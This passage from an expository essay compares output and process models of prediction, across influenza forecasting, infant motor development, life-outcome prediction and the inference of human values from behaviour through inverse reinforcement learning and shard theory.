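| Epitope changes and mutational load | 6.89 | 6.46 |
| Tree shape | 5.68 | 8.40 |
| Tree shape and mutational load | 5.44 | 7.70 |
| Antibody tests and mutational load | 5.82 | 5.97 |
| Measured effects of mutations in one strain | 6.75 | 7.80 |
| Lowest achievable error | 2.60 | 2.28 |

The tree-shape method beat the epitope model in the first period and had the largest error in the second. Much of that error came from a clade called A2/re, which grew from under 15% of viruses to over 50% in a year without becoming any better at escaping antibodies. The method predicted further success, but the clade soon shrank and was extinct by October 2019. Huddleston and colleagues add that the method may have been overfitted to the earlier years.

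The epitope model had a different weakness. Although it was a process model, one of its main parts was a pattern fitted to past behavior. Its 49 epitope sites came from a survey of mutations that had succeeded between 1968 and 2005, and it forecast well only until it had to predict 2006. Huddleston and colleagues then chose 25 new sites using data up to 2015. With these sites, the model's error was 5.71 over the years used to choose them and 8.06 afterward.

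The most reliable model replaced the list of sites with laboratory tests of how well antibodies against older strains still block newer ones. Researchers repeat these tests as the virus changes, so the model's measure of immune escape stays current. More detail about the mechanism was not enough by itself. Another model used the measured effect of every possible single mutation in hemagglutinin, but the measurements came from one 2009 strain, and the model's predictions were worse than assuming no change.

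In the final test, the best model achieved only 19% of the possible improvement over assuming no change. It correctly identified 52% of growing clades and 58% of declining ones. In simulations, a model given every strain's true fitness achieved 49% of the possible improvement. Better knowledge of selection would therefore improve forecasts, but many would still be wrong because of chance.

In a companion study, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether an individual mutation would take over was how common it already was, as expected if selection played no part. A mutation in 30% of viruses had roughly a 30% chance of taking over, even if it had been rising quickly. Tree shape added little to these predictions. It can still be used to pick strains that resemble the future population, because it favors strains near the base of large clades. Future viruses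 mostly descend from ancestors of today's strains rather than from the strains researchers have sampled, so a strain that has changed less from those ancestors is often a closer match.

This also helps explain why choosing a vaccine strain is easier than forecasting clades. Huddleston and colleagues compared the WHO's choices in 12 seasons with the strain closest to the average of the viruses then circulating. That strain was always closer to the next year's viruses than the WHO's choice was, by an average of 2.19 amino acids, and the best model's choices were closer by 2.33. However, a vaccine strain must also grow well in eggs and provoke the right immune response, which the comparison did not measure.

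Shortening the forecast may help more than improving the model. In *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, Huddleston and Bedford (2025) tested the combination of tree shape and mutational load at different ranges. Virus sequences took about three months to become public before the COVID-19 pandemic, so they also tested a one-month delay:

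| Forecast range | Error, three-month delay | Error, one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.78 | 6.77 |
| 9 months | 6.04 | 5.84 |
| 6 months | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 3 months | 3.85 | 3.32 |

mRNA vaccines could cut the forecast range from 12 months to 6. With a three-month delay, this would reduce the error by 1.75 amino acids, about twice the improvement that the best model in the earlier study made over assuming no change. Faster sequencing makes little difference to a 12-month forecast, but for clades with at least 10% of viruses, it halves the typical error in their estimated current share, from 6 to 3 percentage points.

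### Why selection fixes some traits more tightly than others

Selection keeps a trait close to its best value when even small departures greatly reduce fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated these reductions for fig wasps. In a population where all other mothers have equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother alone in a fig increases her fitness by 80% if she has only 10% sons, so a strong bias toward daughters is a safe prediction. Adjusting the ratio to the number of other mothers brings a much smaller benefit. For one of two mothers with 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 lowers her fitness by at most about 0.1%. The best number also depends slightly on the other mother's clutch, falling to 44 if she lays 50 sons among 199 eggs instead of 45 among 210.

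Predicting a response from evolution also requires that the situation came up often enough for selection to act on it. In nature, mothers of the parasitoid *Goniozus nephantidis* usually have a host to themselves. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) compared a refined version of Hamilton's theory with 123 broods from an experiment that included mothers made to share a host. The refined theory explained only 9% of the variation in sex ratio, even with the most favorable assumption about inbreeding. Hamilton's own formula for wasps did worse than predicting the average ratio for every brood. An evolved response can also be triggered in the wrong setting. Mothers of one fig wasp species adjust their sex ratio when females of another species are in the fig, although their offspring will not compete for the same mates. Unfamiliar conditions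 pose a similar problem for deriving human values from evolution.

Finally, prediction is harder when many different traits could meet the same need. A wasp's sex ratio is one number, and the trade-off that determines it is much the same in every generation. An influenza virus, by contrast, can escape antibodies in many ways. The best mutation depends on the rest of the virus and on people's existing immunity, which changes as the virus spreads. Knowing that selection favors escape lets us predict that hemagglutinin will keep changing, but not which amino acids will change next.

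## Predicting what infants will do

Evolution is usually too slow for experimenters to interfere with, but an infant's behavior changes within weeks, and researchers can alter some of the conditions that may cause those changes. Parents and doctors mostly predict what an infant will do from a chart of the ages at which most children first sit, crawl and walk. The chart is an output model because it summarizes when earlier children did these things.

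### Why newborn stepping disappears

A newborn held upright with its feet on a table will usually make alternating leg movements that look like walking. According to *Extended Skill Learning*, these movements disappear at about two months and typically return only when the child starts to walk, toward the end of the first year.

An older explanation was brain maturation. *Effects of body build and arousal on newborn infant stepping* (Thelen, Fisher and colleagues, 1982) reports that researchers widely believed stepping was a primitive reflex and its disappearance a sign that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was maturing. The cortex was supposed to suppress a pattern that lower centers produce. The role of the lower centers is well supported. The review *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* notes that infants born without most of the brain also step, so the spinal cord and brainstem can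 produce the pattern alone.

But infants who have stopped stepping still kick when they lie on their backs, and the joints and muscles work in the same way in both movements, so it is hard to see why the cortex would suppress the pattern in only one position. Esther Thelen, Donna Fisher and Robyn Ridley-Johnson proposed in 1984 that the legs become too heavy. In the first weeks the legs gain fat faster than muscle, and an upright infant has to lift each leg against gravity. Kicking is easier for an infant lying on its back, because gravity helps pull the knee toward the chest once the thigh has passed the vertical.

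*Effects of support surface and optic flow on step-like movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the three studies that won wide acceptance for this account. In the first, infants who gained more weight between two and four weeks of age, and became stockier for their length, tended to step less at four weeks. In the second, researchers attached weights to the legs of four-week-olds, who then stepped significantly less. In the third, they held infants in a tank of water, which made their legs easier to lift, and the infants stepped significantly more.

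The last two results matter most because the heavy-legs account predicted both and the age chart predicted neither. An infant's age and the maturity of its cortex are the same in the tank as on the table, so an age chart can only predict the same behavior in both places.

These experiments show that weight affects stepping, but not that weight gain is why stepping normally disappears or that weight acts by making the leg hard to lift. Barbu-Roth, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Why Does Infant Stepping Disappear*, tested two-month-olds in two experiments with 22 infants each. The infants stepped significantly more when an adult held them in the air than when their feet touched a surface. Their legs weighed the same in both conditions, so the legs could not have been too heavy to lift. When their feet touched the surface, many infants folded at the hips and knees. Barbu-Roth and colleagues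 therefore suggested that the infants were unable or unwilling to support their weight, and so never got into a position from which they could step.

This rival explanation also fits the earlier experiments. An infant has to stand briefly on one leg to take a step, and extra weight makes that harder too. Water supports the whole body as well as the legs, so the tank experiment doesn't show whether it helped infants by making it easier to lift a leg or easier to stand on one.

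Anderson and colleagues then found that the rival explanation does not work at every age. They tested 18 infants between 6 and 13 months old, half of whom could crawl. The crawlers made as many stepping movements on the floor as in the air. The non-crawlers, who averaged eight and a half months old, made fewer on the floor, even though nearly all of them could support their weight. They pushed both legs hard against the floor and seemed frozen there. Anderson and colleagues think that contact with the floor made their legs stiffen, a response that later helps children stand. If so, infants rarely step on a surface at two months and at eight months for different reasons, although the chart shows a single gap covering both ages.

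Philip Zelazo and colleagues reported in 1972 that infants who exercised the movement every day did not lose it. Zelazo attributed this to learning, and Thelen to stronger muscles. The heavy-legs account depends on the relation between infants' leg strength and leg weight. *The Otteroo*, a study of a flotation device for infants, points out that nobody has directly tested this relation, because the experiment is difficult to design.

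The heavy-legs account predicted the direction of two effects that nobody could have predicted from a chart, even though it may be wrong about how weight acts. The chart is still better for ordinary use. To predict whether a three-month-old will step on a table, a doctor with the chart needs only the child's age. The heavy-legs account would require measurements of fat and strength, and it has no formula for converting them into a number of steps.

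### The A-not-B error

The psychologist Jean Piaget discovered another behavior that appears and then disappears with age. An adult hides a toy at place A while an infant watches, and the infant finds it. After one or more such trials, the adult hides the toy at a second place, B, again in full view. Infants between about 7 and 12 months old often still reach for A.

Piaget thought this A-not-B error marked a stage at which infants do not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do to find it, so they repeat the action that worked before. The stage description predicts that a nine-month-old will make the error and that an older child who has acquired the concept will not. It does not explain why a pause of a few seconds should matter.

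But infants usually reach correctly when they can reach immediately, and start to make errors when the adult makes them wait. Linda Smith, Thelen and coauthors reported in 1999 that infants make the same error without a hidden toy. The experimenter waved one of two visible lids to draw attention to it, waited, and pushed both within reach. Infants who had reached repeatedly for the lid at A still reached for it after the experimenter had waved the one at B. An account based on what infants believe about hidden objects has trouble explaining this error, because both lids were in plain sight.

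Infants also made far fewer errors when they sat for the A trials and an adult stood them up for the B trial. The same research group later reduced the error by putting weights on infants' wrists for only one set of trials. These changes make the new reach feel different from the old ones but should not affect an infant's concept of an object, which suggests that part of what infants carry over from the A trials is a memory of a movement.

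### A model of the reach

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, turned this idea into a process model. Its central part is a field of activation, which gives the strength of the infant's tendency to reach in each direction at each moment. Writing u(x, t) for the activation in direction x at time t, the model has the form

τ × du/dt = −u + h + task + cue + memory + interaction

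The time constant τ sets how quickly activation changes. The term −u makes activation fade when nothing sustains it, and h is the level it returns to at rest. The remaining terms work as follows:

1. The task input represents the two lids or covers, which are there throughout. It raises activation equally at A and B, and lids that are close together or hard to see make the two places harder to tell apart.
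2. The cue is the hiding of the toy or the waving of the lid. It strongly raises activation at one place, then stops.
3. The memory input comes from earlier reaches. Each reach to A leaves a trace that raises activation there on the next trial.
4. The interaction lets strongly active neighboring directions support each other and suppress distant ones. It starts only when activation passes a threshold, and it can then keep a plan going after the cue has ended.

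When the lids are close enough, the infant reaches in the direction with the most activation. Because the model includes random disturbances, it gives only the probability of an error. It represents development as a rise in the resting level, h, which brings activation closer to the threshold, so older infants remember the cue for longer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose the cue at B has a strength of 9 and loses 2 units for each second of delay. Two reaches to A leave a memory of strength 2, and six reaches leave one of strength 4. If the infant stands up, only half of the memory carries over. In an older infant, interaction slows the loss of the cue to 1 unit per second:

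| Situation on the B trial | Memory of A | Cue left at B | Predicted reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier reaches, no delay | 4 | 9 | B |
| Six earlier reaches, 3 seconds | 4 | 3 | A |
| Two earlier reaches, 3 seconds | 2 | 3 | B |
| Six earlier reaches, 3 seconds, infant stands up | 2 | 3 | B |
| Six earlier reaches, 3 seconds, stronger cue of 11 | 4 | 5 | B |
| Older infant, six earlier reaches, 3 seconds | 4 | 6 | B |
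| Older infant, six earlier reaches, 6 seconds | 4 | 3 | A |

No line of the table mentions what the infant knows about objects, and the same infant can pass or fail depending on the task. The last two lines also show that a chart of ages can mislead, because the age at which infants "stop making the error" depends on the delay the experimenter used.

### Objections and a simpler rival

The developmental neuroscientist Adele Diamond published a detailed critique of the model alongside it. *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task* (Diamond, 2001) argues that two abilities explain the error: working memory, which infants need to keep in mind where the toy is, and inhibition, which they need to resist repeating a movement that has just earned a reward. Both abilities depend partly on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Monkeys with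 damage to one part of this region fail the task under the same conditions as human infants, and electrical activity over the front of infants' brains changes as their performance improves.

This is also a process model, but it has no equations. Like the field model, it predicts more errors when delays are longer, hiding places are less distinct and the habit of reaching to A is stronger. Diamond argues that it explains all the data that Thelen's group presented, and that the field model's memory of the cue and memory of past reaches correspond to the two abilities in her account. Both accounts predict the same direction of change, so experiments on delay or distinctiveness cannot show which is right.

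Other findings do count against the field model:

- Infants made the error just as often after watching an experimenter retrieve the toy at A as after retrieving it themselves. A memory of the infant's own movements cannot explain this.
- The number of reaches to A had no effect between one and five, although it did matter when there were 8 to 15. In the field model, each additional reach should strengthen the memory.
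- The model predicts that infants will reach at random after the toy has changed sides several times. Diamond had already tested this with repeated changes, and the infants' reaches followed a regular pattern.
- Diamond tested the same infants every two weeks for six months. They still made the error at every age, at longer and longer delays, so the novelty of the task cannot be essential to it.

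Diamond also objects that Thelen's group studied a different task. Their brown lids lay on a brown background with centers 12.5 cm apart, whereas most researchers use contrasting covers, often 28 to 30 cm apart. Thelen's group gave infants four training trials and six further trials at A, instead of the typical one or two. They also moved on to B even if the infant had just reached to the wrong side, so some infants may have had no habit to repeat. These differences limit what the experiments show about Piaget's task, but they matter less for whether the model predicts reaching in the conditions it was built for.

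The model's record there is mixed. Most of the effects it reproduces were known before *The dynamics of embodiment* appeared, and its builders chose input strengths to make the simulations behave like infants. The model therefore fits the effects of delay, distinctiveness and repeated reaches rather than predicting them. The posture effect was a prediction, but it came from the general idea that infants remember movements, not from the equations, which contain directions of reach but no postures. A modeler has to add by hand how much memory survives when an infant stands up, as in the simplified version above.

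A later study provided a better test. If infants make the error because they have built up a stable memory of reaching to A, infants whose reaches still vary a lot should not make it. Melissa Clearfield and colleagues reported in 2006 that five-month-olds reach correctly to B in the version with visible lids, and begin to make the error a few months later. This is hard to explain with Diamond's account, because working memory and inhibition should be worse at five months than at eight. Neither model explains all the results, and the finding that watching is enough to produce the error remains a serious problem for the model with equations.

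### Forecasting a childhood from thousands of variables

The A-not-B model predicts which of two reaches an infant will make, a few seconds ahead, in a situation the experimenter controls. Parents and governments usually want to know about outcomes years away. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how well output models can predict such outcomes.

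The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families repeatedly from the child's birth to age nine, producing almost 13,000 variables for 4,242 families. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The 160 teams could see these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for others.

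The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

so perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores on the held-out data were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is √0.8, or 89%, of the error from predicting the average for every child. With 0.05 it is 97%.

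The organizers compared these results with a simple regression on four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best of the 160 entries, many of which used elaborate machine learning, were only slightly more accurate than the regression.

Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. This is to be expected if the variables contain little information about the outcomes, because every sensible method will then predict values close to the average and miss the same unusual children.

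Ian Lundberg and colleagues later looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families in depth. In a 2024 paper, they separate two sources of error. Some error would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, because important events happened after the last interview used for prediction or because the survey omitted important factors. Whether a caregiver loses a job at 43, for example, depends partly on the employer's business, which no interview with the family records. The rest is learning error, which arises because a few thousand families are too few to reveal a complicated relation. The teams had about six variables for every family whose outcomes they could see. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

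Salganik and colleagues suggest that researchers understand child development rather poorly if understanding is measured by the ability to predict. That measure is too strict for some purposes. Suppose tutoring raises every child's grade average by exactly 0.2 points, half the children receive it, and other factors give their averages a standard deviation of 0.7. A researcher who knows only the exact effect of tutoring would get an R² of just 0.02 in predicting individual children's averages, but could tell a school exactly how much its overall average would rise if it tutored everyone. The Challenge, like Chen's test of school attendance forecasts, did not measure how well anyone can predict the effect of such a change.

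They also do not show that a process model would have done better, since nobody has one for a whole childhood. The closest is Todd and Wolpin's dynamic model of Mexican families, which covers little beyond schooling, work and births. Thelen's group could write down the inputs to a reach because there were only a few and the experimenters controlled them. They could also repeat the task with a longer delay or a different posture and see what changed. Researchers cannot rerun a childhood with a different school or a different father, and they do not know which quantities would describe a nine-year-old's present state. Many of the influences also depend on the child's earlier behavior, as when a teenager chooses friends who then affect how much the teenager studies. A model would have to account for each such step, including how children acquire values.

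## Inferring human values from choices or from how values form

Nobody can yet trace how a child comes to value honesty or money, so researchers usually infer people's values from what they do. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns a lot of it, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. Structural economists do much the same when they estimate a worker's preferences from wages and hours.

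This inference requires a behavioral model, which is a set of assumptions about how people get from what they want to what they do. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best option. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, assumes only that they choose better options more often:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option)

A higher β means the person picks the better option more reliably. If β is 1 and a woman chooses the lake over the museum on 73% of her free days, the lake must be worth 1 unit more to her, because e/(e + 1) is 0.73. If she chooses it on 88% of those days, it is worth 2 units more.

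An inferred reward can be more useful than a record of choices when conditions change. A record of a commuter's routes does not show what she will do when a bridge closes, but someone who has inferred that she wants to get to work quickly can work out another route. Christiano (2015) points out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that an inferred reward can also help a machine get people what they want more effectively than they can themselves. Perfect predictions of what people do would only let the machine imitate them, and to do better it also has to know which of their choices are mistakes.

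### Four explanations for eating a cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone cannot reveal this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the result, her behavior π:

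p(R) = π

Suppose a woman finds a cake in the office kitchen and eats a slice. At least four pairs of wants and planners fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what she wants most | Eats it | Bring more cake |
| To avoid sugar | Gives in to food she can see | Eats it | Keep cake out of sight |
| To avoid everything she chooses | Picks what she wants least | Eats it | Prevent whatever she tries to do |
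| Nothing | Follows fixed habits | Eats it | Nothing helps or harms her |

More observations do not settle the question. If she walks past the cakes in the supermarket, she may have given in to temptation at the office, or she may like cake at work but not at home. If she says she regrets eating it, she may mean it or may only want to seem disciplined. Any reward function fits everything she does if the planner ignores the reward and produces her actual behavior.

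The observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every situation, but still can't identify what she wants. An output model would therefore be enough to predict her behavior, but not to help her.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. But when the person may be irrational in unknown ways, even this may not help.

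### Why simplicity does not solve the problem

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the person's behavior, so a program for any pair that fits is also, with a small addition, a program for the behavior. No pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
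2. The pair with no wants and fixed habits needs little more than a list of the behavior, so it is about as simple as any pair can be. The same is true of a pair in which the person wants only to do exactly what she does.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable must also specify her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. This extra information makes the reasonable pair more complex.
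4. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behavior, much as two minus signs cancel. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, although its wants are exactly the opposite.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Wants and biases may be complicated and still be part of the simplest explanation of what a person does. A similar argument seems to apply to physics, because someone could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and "initial conditions" that list its whole history, but nobody concludes from this that physicists cannot find the laws.

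However, physicists mostly need their theories for prediction, while an observer who could predict a woman's every action would still have to decide which ones to call mistakes. The objection also barely weakens the fourth step. A strict preference for the shortest program might reject the reversed pair for being a few symbols longer, but differences that small depend on the programming language.

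Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior. People make them all the time. Suppose the woman stops eating cake at work once she starts sleeping better. Most observers would say she had wanted to avoid sugar all along and can now resist it. They are assuming that sleep improves self-control and does not change tastes.

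### Assuming a bias or learning it

Researchers can make such assumptions by building known human biases into the behavioral model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models of people who overvalue immediate rewards or dislike risk. With the right model, a bias can even help reveal what a person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards worth 1 and 4 lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic person heads for the larger reward, which shows which of the two she values more.

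Assuming the wrong bias can lead to absurd conclusions about what people value. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who underestimates the work a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes instead that students overvalue immediate rewards might infer that this one enjoys writing late at night, and a machine trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

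Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. One kind planned perfectly, one was shortsighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were impatient in different ways. The other six were the same but chose partly at random. Each method inferred the rewards from the simulated people's movements. The researchers then computed the best route for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the achievable true reward it earned.

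They also tested how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls had changed position. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns are for the perfect planner:

| Treatment of the planner | Moves predicted | Reward earned | Reward earned, average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 61.3 | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to plan with random errors | 59.8 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
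| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 62.0 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 63.6 | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 72.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation of the best plan | 25.7 | 98.1 | 71.9 |

The method that predicted moves best learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, while the one that predicted them worst recovered the rewards almost perfectly. Its predictions were poor partly because several moves are often equally good, and it could pick a different one from the person. As in Boettiger's simulated fishery, choosing a model by how well it predicted would have led to bad decisions. The result also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the network that learned from scratch was the only one with no information about how rational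 people are or what they want.

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, as long as the network started with some such information. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network's approximation. Their averages only partly support this. The exact calculation did best with all six people who made no random errors, including the biased ones, but with two of the people who made random errors, it earned less than 9% of the achievable reward.

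The successful methods also assumed that a person plans the same way in every task. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, and the experiment involved no real people.

### How small errors spread

Every behavioral model will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward.

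A researcher whose only error is using the wrong β still ranks the options correctly. If the true β in the earlier example is 2, the lake is worth 0.5 units more than the museum instead of 1, so it still ranks higher.

A wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values something because it comes later, can do far more damage. Suppose a woman does not care whether she visits a park. She values tomorrow's rewards at 0.95 of today's, but an observer thinks the figure is 0.90. The observer could infer that she gains 900 units when she arrives and loses 1,000 when she leaves the next day. At the assumed rate, these cancel out:

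900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0

The inferred rewards therefore fit her indifference. At her real rate, the visit would be worth

900 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −50

and a machine that trusted these rewards would keep her away from parks. A smaller error in the rate does not rule this out, because the observer could have inferred larger gains and losses that also cancel.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the standard behavioral models, however small the error in the discount rate. The same is true of small errors about what a person's actions will lead to. Small errors in the observed frequencies of choices can also lead to wrong inferences under models like Boltzmann rationality.

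These are worst cases. A method biased toward small rewards would have correctly inferred that the park was worth nothing to her. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the set of candidate rewards, but this works only if the set includes the true reward. *Human irrationality* also tested particular biases and found that inferred rewards improved as the behavioral model became more accurate. Small errors in the model are therefore not always disastrous, but there is no guarantee that they will be harmless.

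### Values and surface preferences

Language models can guess what a person wants from a few examples, without an explicit reward function. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that she values explanations or that she prefers family doctors. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of inference language models make.

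In each test, a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user always preferred an option that combined one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm and formal language, to an option that combined justice and informal language. The model then had to predict a choice between avoiding harm in informal language and justice in formal language. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value:

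score = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

Random guessing scores 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. They were all released by April 2025, so they are well behind today's models. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same developers. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. Scores also varied by value, and the score for tradition was 0.51.

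The number of examples made almost no difference. This is unsurprising because the value and the surface feature always occurred together, so 40 examples could not separate them any better than 5. The examples do not show which prediction is correct, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the benchmark's scoring contains a normative assumption.

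The low scores with explicit instructions are more informative, because those instructions supply the assumption. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out the value from the examples. Human participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time when told which value a user preferred, but this is not a human score on the same task, because the models had to infer the value themselves.

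Choices are only an indirect measure of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most left values undefined and used preferences as a substitute.

### Predicting values from the conditions of youth

The alternative is to predict values from the process that forms them. In 1971, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart did this by assuming that people prioritize whatever is scarce and that their priorities are largely settled by early adulthood. Western Europeans who grew up after the Second World War had known more prosperity and safety than their parents. Inglehart therefore predicted that they would care less about economic and physical security and more about freedom and self-expression, and that societies would gradually change as younger generations replaced older ones.

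Inglehart asked survey respondents to choose the two most important of four goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose the first two as materialists and those who chose the last two as postmaterialists. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest Europeans surveyed, while the two groups were about equal in size among the youngest.

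This pattern has another obvious explanation, which is that people become more materialist as they age. A single survey cannot distinguish between the two, but they lead to different predictions. The following invented figures are percentages of postmaterialists:

| Age | 1970 | 1990, if values change with age | 1990, if each generation keeps its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 45 | 14 | 14 | 24 |
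| 65 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Average | 14 | 14 | 21 |

The third column shows what an output model predicts if it assumes that people, as they age, will take on the values older people held in the 1970 survey. The results of later surveys were much closer to the last column. In 2006, the generations first surveyed in 1970 were still about as postmaterialist as they had been then. In Western Europe as a whole, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the early 1970s, but the groups were about equal by the 2000s.

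Critics objected that the surveys partly measured the state of the economy. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list of goals included rising prices but not unemployment. In the early 1980s inflation fell and unemployment rose. People worried about jobs had no suitable goal to choose, and some who would once have chosen prices now chose free speech or more say in government, which made them look more postmaterialist even though they felt no more secure. In 1999 Clarke and other colleagues reported experiments in Canada and Germany in which replacing prices with unemployment considerably changed how many people counted as materialists. They argued that much of the shift toward postmaterialism since the early 1980s came from the questionnaire.

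Inglehart accepted that inflation affected the answers in particular years. But inflation affects young and old people at the same time, so it does not easily explain why the gap between generations lasted for decades. The evidence for lasting generational differences is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the overall shift. Inglehart predicted the direction of the shift but not its size, so his success does not show how accurately such a model could forecast.

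The prediction was about averages over millions of people. Inglehart's model does not explain why two people who grew up in equally secure homes can have very different values.

### Learning values from simple rewards

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, is a model of how an individual's values form. It assumes that genes build a fairly simple reward system into the brain, which responds to things like sugar and friendly faces, and that people learn the rest. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives an example. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward system. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, so the person is more likely to have similar thoughts around friends. After many such events, the person has a "shard", a learned influence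 on decisions that is active only in some situations.

On this view, the woman in the kitchen may have one shard that activates when she sees cake and another that activates when she plans her shopping. There may then be no single answer to what she "really" wants. Shard theory explains why such conflicts occur, but it has no equations for predicting how strong a shard will become or which shard will determine a choice.

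In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, which is learning to associate situations, actions and rewards. But it leaves out top-down influences, which can make learned values depend less on the situation. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may start refusing meat everywhere, without first being rewarded for it in each setting.

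The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Twin and adoption studies show that differences in many values are partly heritable. Miller cites an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 human traits and about 0.4 for political values. Growing up in the same family usually has a small effect. The heritability of some traits also rises with age, and for intelligence it goes from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth.

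This evidence counts against any claim that people differ in their values only because of their experiences, but it does not show that people are born with their values. Suppose everyone in a town has the same experiences, but some people's genes make their reward systems respond more strongly to company. The differences in how much they value friendship would then all be genetic, even though each person had learned to value it. Heritability may also rise with age because adults choose more of their own surroundings. A sociable person seeks out company and so gets more chances to learn to enjoy it.

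Miller and the theory's proponents also disagree about what genes can specify. Turner and Pope argue that the genome cannot directly make people fear death, because it cannot locate where the learned concept of death will form in each brain. Miller replies that evolution does not need to locate anything, because genes that happen to build a more useful brain spread, just as genes that build a better eye do. That reply shows that selection can produce complex inborn traits, but not how a gene could act on a concept that a child has yet to learn.

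### Could natural selection have predicted human values?

An observer who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans could have predicted some of their values. Parents who neglected their children left fewer descendants in every generation, so parental love is about as safe a prediction as a wasp's bias toward daughters. The observer could also have expected people to enjoy energy-rich food, want sex, care about their reputation and favor relatives.

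However, the observer might also have predicted, mostly wrongly, that people would want as many descendants as possible. People use contraception, and in most rich countries they have too few children to keep the population constant. Christiano notes that if we look for a principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing, the most likely one is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by human values.

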